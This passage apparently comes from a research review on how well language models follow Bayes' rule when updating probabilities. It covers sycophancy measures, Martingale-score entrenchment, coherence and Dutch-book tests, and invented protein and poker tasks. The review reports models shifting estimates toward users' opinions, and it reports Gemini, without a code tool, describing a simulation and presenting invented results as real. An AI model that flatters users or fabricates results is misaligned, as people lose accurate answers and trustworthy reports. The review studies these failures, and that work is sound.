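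To study sycophancy, Atwell and colleagues ask for the posterior under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contains no opinion. In the second, it mentions that a person with a randomly chosen name believes X will happen. In the third, the user believes it. The difference between the second and third conditions measures how much more the model moves because the opinion is the user's:

shift = log odds with the user's opinion − log odds with the third party's opinion

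A move from 0.80 to 0.90, for example, is a shift of 0.81.

The researchers tested six models on predicting how conversations end, judging whether actions are moral, and judging whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country. They asked the models to state each probability as a percentage.

| Model | Shift from no opinion to the user's opinion | Shift from a third party's opinion to the user's |
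|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o mini shifted almost as much for a stranger as for the user. Without the third-party condition to show this, it would look more sycophantic than Phi-4.

The comparison assumes that the user's opinion is no stronger evidence than the stranger's. A user who had taken part in the negotiation would know more about it, so a model should revise its belief more in response. The comparison could also understate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues point out that a user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it, so the third-party condition may already include some sycophancy.

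### When sycophancy reduces error

BASIL's second measure is the typical distance between the posterior a model gives and the one its answers imply, calculated by squaring the distances, averaging them and taking the square root. BASIL compares this error with and without the user's opinion.

In the negotiation example, the implied posterior is 0.67. If the model estimates 0.80 and the user's opinion moves it to 0.90, its error rises from 0.13 to 0.23. If a more cautious model estimates 0.50 and moves to 0.60, its error falls from 0.17 to 0.07. The second model had responded too little to the buyer's offer, and its tendency to agree with the user happened to move its estimate closer to 0.67, so the smaller error doesn't mean it became better at weighing the offer.

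Both effects appeared in the experiments. The user's opinion raised models' error by 0.03 to 0.21 where they had already overshot the implied posterior, and lowered it by 0.09 to 0.36 where they had undershot. Across all cases, the change was only between −0.03 and +0.06 because the two effects largely cancelled out. The increases are partly arithmetic, since raising a posterior that is already too high must increase its error.

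This measure has a more serious problem than the first. The implied posterior reflects the buyer's offer but not anyone's opinion, so it gives opinions no weight as evidence. If the user's opinion had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a Bayesian who learned about both the offer and the opinion would end at 0.75, and BASIL would count the difference between 0.75 and 0.67 as error.

Most of the error was also present without any opinion in the prompt, when it ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Some of this may come from bad updating, and some from unreliable answers about likelihoods. Wording also affected the average error, which rose from about 0.31 to 0.43 when the researchers asked how many times out of ten a model would call the statement true. A model's stated probabilities can also leave out information that affects its decisions, as Yamin and colleagues found with medical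 diagnoses.

Extreme answers can make this kind of test too easy to pass. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (*Bayesian Hypocrisy*, 2026) also compares models' posteriors with those their own answers imply. In one experiment, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, because the models assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires a posterior of 1 for the other hypothesis, given any prior above zero, so a model could pass without using its prior.

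### Correcting the answers and training the model

Atwell and colleagues tried to reduce the error without retraining the models. They first used questions with known answers to calibrate the priors, replacing each stated prior with a figure closer to the observed frequency. This changed the odds of the prior by some factor, and they then multiplied the odds of the stated posterior by the same factor.

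Suppose deals happen in only 25% of the negotiations where the model's prior for a deal is 0.40. Calibration halves the prior odds, from 0.67 to 0.33. It therefore also halves the odds of the stated posterior, lowering the probability from 0.80 to 0.67. The implied posterior falls from 0.67 to 0.50. Correcting only the prior would mean comparing a stated posterior of 0.80 with an implied one of 0.50. In the experiments, correcting the prior alone increased the average error, while correcting the stated posterior as well reduced it.

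However, this method can't improve how a model weighs evidence. In the example, the stated posterior still has twice the odds of the implied one, and the gap in probability has grown from 0.13 to 0.17. The gap would have shrunk if calibration had moved both posteriors close to 0 or 1, where the same ratio of odds produces a smaller difference in probability.

The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 1B using two methods that don't require data on what really happened. For BayesSFT, they selected the 600 posteriors, 200 from each task, that best matched those implied by the model's own answers, and trained the model to give them both with and without opinions in the prompt. For BayesDPO, they trained the model to prefer whichever of two possible posteriors was closer to the implied one.

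| Llama 3.2 1B | No opinion to third party's | Third party's to user's | No opinion to user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| After BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| After BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Both methods significantly reduced the distance from the implied posteriors. BayesSFT also made the model treat users and strangers much more alike, but partly by making it follow strangers. When the researchers asked each question five times instead of once, the total shift was 0.51 before training, 0.77 after BayesSFT and 0.34 after BayesDPO.

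The training targets were the same whether or not the prompt contained an opinion, so a model that learned them perfectly would ignore all opinions. It would no longer be sycophantic, but it would also ignore experts. To avoid this, the targets would have to account for how much evidence each opinion provides.

### Do larger updates follow stronger evidence?

BASIL measures how far each posterior is from the implied one. We can also ask whether a model moves further when its own likelihoods call for a larger move. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, measure this with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. They compare two possibilities, c₁ and c₂, before and after a piece of evidence x:

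expected update = log [P(x | c₁) ÷ P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) ÷ P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) ÷ P(c₂)]

The coefficient is the correlation between the two over many comparisons. Using pairs avoids listing every possibility, because Bayes' rule divides the probabilities of c₁ and c₂ by the same number, which cancels in their ratio.

Suppose the question is whether a speaker's favourite composer is Bruch or Paganini, and the evidence is a sentence about lyrical melodies. If a model gives that sentence four times as much probability after "Bruch" as after "Paganini", the expected update is log 4, or 1.39. If the sentence only doubles the model's odds of Bruch against Paganini, the observed update is log 2, or 0.69. The update is in the right direction but, on the log scale, only half as large as it should be.

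Imran and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate possibilities, evidence and short conversation histories in ten categories, which gave 6,460 comparisons. They read the probabilities directly from the models' tokens and tested only pre-trained models. In the table below, each arrow goes from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family, and the slope is the size of the observed updates relative to the expected ones. A perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 1.

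| Family | Parameters, billions | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 → 12 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 15 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Larger models were more coherent. Across all the models tested, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks. But even the larger models updated in the expected direction only about three-quarters of the time.

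A high correlation coefficient doesn't guarantee that updates are the right size. A model that always moved one-tenth as far as it should would have a correlation of 1, so the slope matters too. The choice of measure may also explain a disagreement with earlier work. A 2023 study by Fluri and colleagues, which measured the size of errors, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that measures of this kind penalize models for being more confident.

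The low slopes suggest that models update too little, but they may partly reflect the method. The slope was lower when the evidence was less probable, and a whole sentence usually has a tiny probability that depends heavily on its wording. Random errors in the expected updates would also lower the slope, even if the model weighed evidence correctly. Hofweber and colleagues argue that purely pre-trained models have no beliefs to revise.

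Sobotka and colleagues used the same coefficient to study the chat models in their strategic games. In early rounds, the coefficient was much higher for the models' internal estimates than for their stated probabilities. The stated probabilities also became less Bayesian as the games went on.

### Predicting the next update

The second method is to look for patterns in a series of updates. A Bayesian's updates have the martingale property, which means that the expected posterior equals the prior. In the Bruch example, the model's credence will rise to 0.63 with probability 0.38 and fall to 0.10 with probability 0.62, so its expected credence is 0.30, the same as its starting credence. If the expected credence were higher than the current one, the model should raise its credence now.

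He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this property into a test. They take many questions, record a model's prior b and its update Δb on each, and fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. If it is positive, high credences tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model becomes more convinced of what it already thought, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A score of 0.1 means that a credence of 0.9 rises by 0.08 more than a credence of 0.1 does, or falls by 0.08 less.

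They studied how models updated their beliefs while reasoning, without new outside evidence. The models answered forecasting questions from *Metaculus* and the betting site *Polymarket*, assessed opinions posted on the forum *r/ChangeMyView* to invite counterarguments, and judged whether a conference should accept a research paper. A separate judge model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a credence after each step.

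Models reasoned step by step on their own in 54 setups, which combined six models, three kinds of question and three system prompts. The score was positive in 51 of them. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for *r/ChangeMyView*. These figures are for a single step, so the effect could accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. Telling models to question their own opinions made little difference on average. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none of the 18 was clearly different from zero.

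The judge is instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the scores may measure how the reasoning would persuade a reader rather than how the model's credence changed. But random errors by the judge can't explain the positive scores. If the judge rates a prior too high by chance, its next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes the score down.

Higher scores were associated with worse forecasts. When models reasoned alone about forecasts, a score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. He and colleagues did not establish the same relationship for paper decisions, possibly because reviewers' decisions are themselves unreliable.

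### How a perfect updater can fail

The martingale property concerns an average weighted by the agent's own credences. He et al. instead average what actually happened across many questions. The two averages can differ if the agent's priors are poorly calibrated.

Suppose a model gives half of a set of statements a prior of 0.6 and the other half 0.4, and that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are true. The model then learns all the answers and correctly moves each credence to 1 or 0. Its average credence rises by 0.2 in the first group and falls by 0.2 in the second. The average updates therefore differ by 0.4 between groups whose priors differ by 0.2, which gives a Martingale Score of +2. By this score the model looks extremely entrenched, although it updated perfectly.

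| Prior | Share of statements that are true | Average update | Martingale Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 80% and 20% | +0.2 and −0.2 | +2 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 70% and 30% | −0.2 and +0.2 | −0.5 |

Overconfident priors have the opposite effect, as the last row shows. Weaker evidence reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If the first model received a single report that was right 80% of the time, instead of the answers, it would still score about +0.7.

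He and colleagues' proof that a Bayesian should score zero doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the average update across the test questions is zero at every prior. For an agent that updates correctly when the answers come out, this means assuming that its priors are calibrated. Yet He and colleagues say that language models are often poorly calibrated, which is one of their reasons for using a judge. The score can mislead when a model has bad priors but updates correctly. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models predicting biased coins departed from Bayes' rule mainly because of bad priors, not bad updates.

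Poor calibration probably doesn't explain the forecasting results. If models had started out too cautious and then rightly become more confident, higher scores should have gone with better forecasts, but they went with worse ones. This check requires known outcomes, which *r/ChangeMyView* lacks, so a positive score there could reflect either entrenchment or a mistaken expectation about which arguments the model would meet.

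An agent can also be biased when its score is near zero. In their model of an agent that doesn't fully trust its source, Noor and Yang prove that every departure from the martingale property takes one of three forms. The agent may move further toward what it already believes, which tends to make the slope positive, or away from it, which tends to make the slope negative. It may also move toward one particular answer regardless of its prior. This third bias can leave the slope near zero and appear in the constant, β₀, which the Martingale Score leaves out.

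*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested whether models' updates were predictable as they received experimental results. The models overreacted to the data and seemed to overwrite most of their prior at the first step. This is the opposite of entrenchment, and it suggests that findings about models reasoning alone may not apply when they receive new evidence.

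### Letting the model supply its own evidence

One way to avoid the calibration problem is to average over the model's own probabilities instead of over events in the world. Yamin and colleagues did this in their test on patients, weighting each possible detail by the probability the model gave it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the martingale property in *From Drift to Coherence*. They ask a model to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. The model draws each answer from its own probabilities, so those probabilities shouldn't drift on average, whether or not they are well calibrated.

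In Llama 3.1 8B's list of answers to a question from a common-sense test, the average probabilities drifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given in separate conversations removed much of the drift. Kim and colleagues also trained models to make their early probabilities match their later ones, which reduced the drift further.

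Greater coherence didn't always improve calibration. On the common-sense test, Llama's calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and how often it was right) was 0.107 when it answered once in the ordinary way. Starting with five earlier answers raised the error to 0.197, although the drift was smaller. Adding the training lowered it to 0.067, with accuracy almost unchanged at 77%. On a science test, however, the trained model's error was 0.194 when it started from only one earlier answer, compared with 0.125 for ordinary answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't make a model well calibrated.

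Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests newer models on a related requirement. Suppose a report supports a claim, and we don't know whether its source is careful or careless. A model might give a probability of 0.70 that the source is careful. It might also give the claim a probability of 0.90 if the source is careful and 0.50 if it isn't. Its overall probability for the claim should then be

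0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.78

If the model says 0.70 when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and measured the gap in log odds, which here is 0.42. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate persistent inconsistencies from those that depended on the wording.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|
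| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The persistent gap gives more weight to large errors and comes from a smaller set of questions, so it can exceed the average gap. It was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but much of GLM's arose because its answers changed with the wording of the question. Averaging several answers would therefore help GLM more than Gemini.

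All seven models were nearly consistent on simple artificial problems that stated every probability, with average gaps of at most 0.055. Claims made up of several linked parts were harder. DeepSeek still had a persistent gap of 0.36 across all the questions that stated every probability. When models had to judge the linked claims from descriptions such as "usually", the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku. Longer reasoning didn't make models more consistent.

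Such tests are harder to pass when the questions are asked in separate conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation but often broke basic laws of probability across several. With its earlier answers in context, a model can make later ones fit. This shows that it can apply the rules, but not that its credences were coherent to begin with.

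### What coherence shows about accuracy

If a model's probabilities are incoherent, at least one of them is inaccurate. For example, if it gives 0.70 and 0.90 for the same probability, at least one answer is off by 0.10 or more, whatever the correct value is. Potash's questions had known answers, so inconsistency could be compared with actual error. Within every model, larger gaps between answers went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). The direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less.

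Coherence tests could therefore identify answers that someone should check, but they don't reveal which answer is wrong. Where Gemini was inconsistent, its direct answer was usually worse than the one calculated from its other probabilities, whereas for DeepSeek and Claude Haiku the calculated answer was worse.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a more complete test based on Dutch books. In the earlier example, a model has credences of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation. A bookmaker can sell it a bet on each that pays £1 if it wins, for a total of £1.05. Exactly one bet will win, so the bookmaker is guaranteed a profit of £0.05, or 2.5% of the total stake (£1 per bet). For any finite set of credences, a computer can find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit relative to the total stake, and developers could use that profit as a penalty in training. Bruno de Finetti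 proved that this profit is zero exactly when the credences obey the laws of probability, so if a model passes, no other test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent.

But the earlier model that was 90% sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia would also pass. Andrews reports that other researchers have found that more consistent models are better forecasters. This makes consistency useful evidence about a model's accuracy, but training a model only to be consistent might not make it more accurate.

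*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for models to take evidence into account and measures how far each departs from the update that Bayes' rule requires. Some were almost exactly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb that the models had learned. The rules of thumb often led to better results on practical tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' own probabilities describe the world badly, so applying Bayes' rule to them exactly can make results worse, as it did with the faulty search tool.

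BayesSFT and BayesDPO call for caution because they train a model to update consistently with its own likelihoods, whether or not those likelihoods are right. Researchers need tasks with a known correct posterior, such as those in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, to tell whether an error comes from the model's update or its likelihoods.

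## How close do models come when the correct posterior is known?

An experimenter can calculate exactly what a model should believe about an invented world. The experimenter chooses a prior and likelihoods, states both in the prompt, supplies some evidence, and uses Bayes' rule to compute a reference posterior. Because the prompt contained the right prior and likelihoods, any difference between the model's answer and the reference is an error in updating.

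Filbry, Melo and Gal, in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built such worlds out of fictional proteins. In one example, a protein is equally likely to be Xylocorein, Thalassogen, Nebulase or Cryovitin. Each protein's Helix-Torsion Index, a made-up property, follows its own bell curve, with an average of −0.78 for Xylocorein and 0.94 for Nebulase. A test shows that this protein's index is −1.47. At that value, the height of the curve is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. Since the priors are equal, the reference posterior for Xylocorein is 0.354 ÷ (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Nebulase gets the remaining 0.033.

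Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357 when it had to answer without reasoning first. It correctly ruled out two proteins and correctly ranked Xylocorein as the most probable, but it treated evidence with a likelihood ratio of 29 as if the ratio were 1.8.

Filbry and colleagues measure such errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also gave the average gain in log score from a correct update. Here it is the expected loss in log score when the model gives its own answer instead of the reference posterior. Gemma's answer has a divergence of 0.32, where 0 would be a perfect answer.

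The measure penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still plausible, and much less for keeping some probability on a hypothesis that the evidence has ruled out. Filbry and colleagues chose it because a scientist who wrongly discards a hypothesis may never return to it. A probability of exactly zero could make the divergence infinite, so they replaced very small probabilities with one in a million.

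### Bets within and across conversations

An answer can be compared with a posterior only if it is a coherent set of probabilities, so Filbry and colleagues first looked for Dutch books. They wrote 30 sets of related questions about future events and put them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, Gemini gave answers such as these:

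| Requirement | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation sum to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | It does not: 88% |
| A stronger claim is no more probable than a weaker one | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas in October 2026: 60% | At least 75%: 80% |
| Wording makes no difference | At least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

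Going by its answers on Donbas, Gemini should be willing to buy a ticket that pays £100 if "at least 75%" is true for £80, and to sell the same kind of ticket on "at least 70%" for £60. It would then lose at least £20 whatever happened.

Across separate conversations, almost every combination of model and requirement had a violation rate above 50%. When the earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, the rate fell for all three models, to 3 of the 30 sets for Gemini and 1 of 30 for Gemma.

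The rates are high partly because the test counts any discrepancy, however small. Some sets also contain six thresholds, and a set fails if any pair is in the wrong order. One pair of supposedly equivalent questions asks whether courts will "block" or "strike down" restrictions on postal voting. Qwen gave these 70% and 60%, which may not be a mistake, because a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Still, the rates within a conversation were low, which the next tests needed because they put the prior, the evidence and the answer in the same conversation.

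### Animals and invented proteins

In Twenty Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. No one can specify the correct likelihood of every answer for every animal, so Filbry and colleagues calculated the reference from the model's own likelihoods, much as BASIL does.

Suppose the animal is known to live in Africa and be active at night, and only the sand cat and the golden jackal remain as candidates. When asked about each question separately, a model gives these answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 for the sand cat, and 0.6 and 0.6 for the jackal. The products are 0.72 and 0.36, so the reference posterior for the sand cat is 0.72 ÷ 1.08, or 0.67. The model also judges how well each animal fits the whole history, and the researchers rescale these judgments to sum to 1 and compare them with the reference posterior. This test checks only whether the model's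 beliefs are consistent with each other, so a model with false beliefs, such as that penguins can fly, might still pass.

The model can add new animals to its list after every question. Strict Bayesian updating doesn't allow this. An animal missing from the first list would have a prior of zero, so the model could never guess it.

Filbry and colleagues generated five protein worlds in which a model's posterior can be checked against an external reference. Each world has eight proteins, eight properties and six experiments. Each protein was the right answer in one run, which gave 40 runs. In the simple version, an experiment reveals one property exactly, and a short formula gives the likelihood. In the hard version, the properties depend on one another, and each experiment mixes several of them with random noise. No formula gives the likelihood, so the reference comes from a simulation that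 draws 30,000 random samples for each protein.

### Reasoning and code

Without reasoning, all five models tested were far from the reference after only a few pieces of evidence, in both Twenty Questions and the simple protein worlds. Two of the models were from 2024 (Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 32B) and three were from 2026 (Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 35B). In the protein worlds, the older models did no better than chance, while the newer ones often identified the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

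Filbry and colleagues then switched on reasoning for the three newer models. In the Xylocorein example, Gemma 4 31B gave exactly 0.967 and 0.033. Across the simple worlds, the divergence stayed close to zero however many experiments the model was given. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers that ran out of space before the last step. Reasoning also greatly reduced the divergence in Twenty Questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. However, after finding the right answer, the models went on checking it for thousands of tokens.

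Reasoning alone was not enough in the hard worlds. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers after two experiments in an example with four proteins.

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.372 | 0.102 | 0.546 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.266 | 0.847 | 0.000 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.214 | 0.008 | 0.454 |
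| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.043 | 0.000 |

With reasoning only, Gemini set up the problem correctly and noted that it needed a simulation. It had no means of running one, but it described the procedure anyway and reported invented results. Its answer has a divergence of about 1.07. (Gemma 4 31B didn't invent results in this situation.)

When prompted not to simulate, Gemini reasoned from the average value of each property and assigned zero probability to two proteins whose correct posterior probabilities totaled 42%. Under Bayes' rule, no later experiment could raise those probabilities above zero. Replacing the zeros with one in a million gives a divergence of about 4.9.

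With access to Python, Gemini wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein and came within 0.014 of the reference on every protein. The reference is also a simulation, so random sampling could explain differences of this size.

### What a wrong posterior costs

Scientists use their current beliefs to decide what to test next. In the protein worlds, a program chose each experiment by its expected information gain, which is how much the experiment should reduce uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

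Suppose only two proteins are left and a test would tell them apart. If the evidence supports probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the test's expected information gain is 0.97 bits. A model that has overreacted and assigns them 0.99 and 0.01 would calculate an expected gain of only 0.08 bits, so it would have little reason to run the test.

To measure this loss, Filbry and colleagues compared each model with a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. They recorded how much probability each gave to the right answer. A model that becomes certain after one experiment will sometimes be right and beat the Bayesian agent, so they averaged over all 40 runs. Without reasoning, every model ended more than 30 percentage points behind the Bayesian agent in both Twenty Questions and the simple protein worlds. The weaker models ended up giving almost no probability to the right animal.

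Reasoning brought all three newer models closer to the Bayesian agent, and Gemma 4 31B matched it in the simple protein worlds. Gemini matched it in the hard ones once it could run code.

These results affect how developers should build such systems. BED-LLM, a recent system for Twenty Questions, doesn't use the language model to update beliefs. The model only estimates how probable an answer is for a particular animal, and a separate program combines the estimates. Filbry and colleagues found that the three newer reasoning models guessed about as well with a simple prompt as they did inside BED-LLM, and sometimes better. The researchers would still keep a written record of the model's credences, because its answers can conflict from one conversation to the next.

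### Evidence that arrives over many turns

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) studied how models' beliefs change during a long conversation. It adapted a classic psychology experiment in which people see chips drawn one by one from a bag and judge which of two bags the chips came from. The study tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It measured their credences by the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters, without letting them reason first.

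Their simplest task uses a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is

(1 + number of heads) ÷ (2 + number of flips)

With a uniform prior, the correct estimate of a coin's probability of heads after 8 heads in 10 flips is 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. The models saw 100 flips of coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, with running totals in the prompt so that they didn't need to count. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1.

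The larger models' apparent overreaction may come partly from how the question was asked. The prompt asked the model to predict the next flip with a single letter. Someone who knows that a coin lands heads 75% of the time should answer "heads" every time, so a probability near 1 for that letter could reflect a sensible choice of answer rather than an exaggerated credence. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers don't directly reveal what a model believes.

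The number of flips per message also affected the error, although it doesn't change the posterior under Bayes' rule. Qwen 2.5 3B had an average error of 0.26 when it received one flip per message, 0.15 when it received ten and 0.18 when it received all 100 at once. Larger models were less sensitive to how the flips were grouped.

In the second task, a model sees 50 ratings by one user, works out which of four types the user belongs to and predicts the user's rating of another film. The researchers replaced titles and genres with meaningless labels so that knowledge of films couldn't help. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if no outcome has a positive probability in both.

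| Model | Distance from reference, user's type | Distance from reference, film rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Llama 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Llama 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The largest models identified the user's type best, but their ratings were further from the reference than those of the smallest models. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can infer something about a user without using it properly in a prediction. Stating the inferred type in the prompt improved some models' predictions, but the gains were modest and uneven.

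However, the comparison on ratings isn't quite fair to the models, because they learned only the average rating that each type gave each film, while the reference used the full spread of ratings. If the correct probability of four stars is 0.40 and a model gives it a probability of 1, the model's distance is 0.60, even though four stars may be the best single guess. Larger models may have scored worse because they put more probability on one rating.

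The third task has no exact posterior to compare against, because the evidence is ordinary language. Models read roughly 100 social conflicts posted on Reddit and judged whether the poster was at fault. When the facts came from a simulated user in conversation rather than as a plain series of statements, models were less likely to blame the user. This bias was strongest early on. The larger models reduced it as more damaging facts arrived, while the smaller ones mostly kept it. Whether the user sounded apologetic or defensive made no significant difference to the final verdict.

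Samanta and colleagues also simulated patients who exaggerated or played down their symptoms. The strongest models came to assign a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true style of reporting, but didn't reliably correct for that style when judging urgency. Even with patients who reported accurately, models misjudged 54% to 95% of urgent cases, often calling them emergencies.

### Updates that hardly follow the evidence

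In poker, an opponent's bets are evidence about hidden cards. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain (2026) collected 1,084 beliefs that Llama 3.1 70B stated about an opponent's hand in two-player games. They calculated one reference from the cards alone and another from both the cards and the opponent's actions.

The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. The strength of the evidence therefore explained less than 1% of the variation in the model's updates, so shrinking them all by the same factor wouldn't correct them. Llama also gave trash, the weakest class of poker hands, a probability of 17% when the reference gave 66%.

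The reference depends on assumptions about how the opponent plays, so a model that assumed a different style could reasonably reach different beliefs. That could explain some disagreement about particular bets, but it is unlikely to explain a correlation so close to zero.

Sobotka and colleagues found a less severe problem in the internal estimates of Llama 3.1 70B and two other models. The first and most recent moves in a game influenced these estimates more than the moves in between. If an opponent's strategy is fixed, each move should count the same wherever it comes in the sequence.

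Llama 3.1 70B dates from July 2024, and newer reasoning models play better poker. But *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) found that they still didn't seem to consider the range of hands that they and their opponents might hold. GPT-5.3, the best of them, also misread about 2% of its own hands, for example by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. These findings come from the models' play and written reasoning, so they don't measure how far the models' credences were from a correct posterior.

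Newer models do revise their probabilities in a regular way on some tasks. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and several older models 4,975 reasoning problems. They asked for probabilities before and after showing the models signals such as a checker's scores for each answer, and fitted this equation:

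log new probability = α × (log old probability + log signal) + constant

If the signal were a true likelihood, an α of 1 would give Bayes' rule. With prior odds of 3 and a signal that favours the same answer by 4 to 1, an α of 1 gives odds of 12, and an α of 0.5 gives odds of about 3.5. The equation explained about 76% of the variation on average. But the researchers constructed the signals, and no one knows their true likelihoods, so the fit doesn't show that the updates were correct. Even a model that ignored the signal could fit quite well, because its new probabilities would match its old ones.

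### Does the truth become more probable each turn?

Researchers can also skip the reference posterior and record how much probability a model gives to the true answer after each turn. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* (2025) did this in Twenty Questions. Qwen3 models struggled to update their beliefs even when the researchers controlled for question quality, although further training helped.

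Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, define the change at each turn as

change = log (probability of the true answer now) − log (its probability one turn ago)

Two small Qwen3 models followed games of Twenty Questions that DeepSeek V3.2 had played, so that their own questions couldn't affect the results. On average, the probability they assigned to the secret word rose steadily, and it rose faster in games that DeepSeek won. In another test, the models won more games when they proposed eight questions at each turn and the researchers used the one whose answer raised this probability most. This method requires knowing the secret word, so it is only useful for checking the measure.

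The two sets of findings on Qwen3 are compatible. A model's credence in the truth can rise every turn but by much less than the evidence warrants, and this measure has no reference against which to detect the shortfall.

Suppose a secret animal is equally likely to be any of 50, and the answer to a question rules out half of them. The correct credence in each remaining animal rises from 0.02 to 0.04, so its natural log rises by 0.69. Suppose a model instead raises its credence in the otter to 0.10 and divides the other 0.90 equally among the other 24 remaining animals. If the secret animal is the otter, the log of the model's credence in it rises by 1.61. The model then looks better than a perfect Bayesian, although nothing in the answer favoured the otter. Over many games in which each of the 25 animals is the secret equally often, the model's average rise is 0.67, slightly below the Bayesian's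 0.69.

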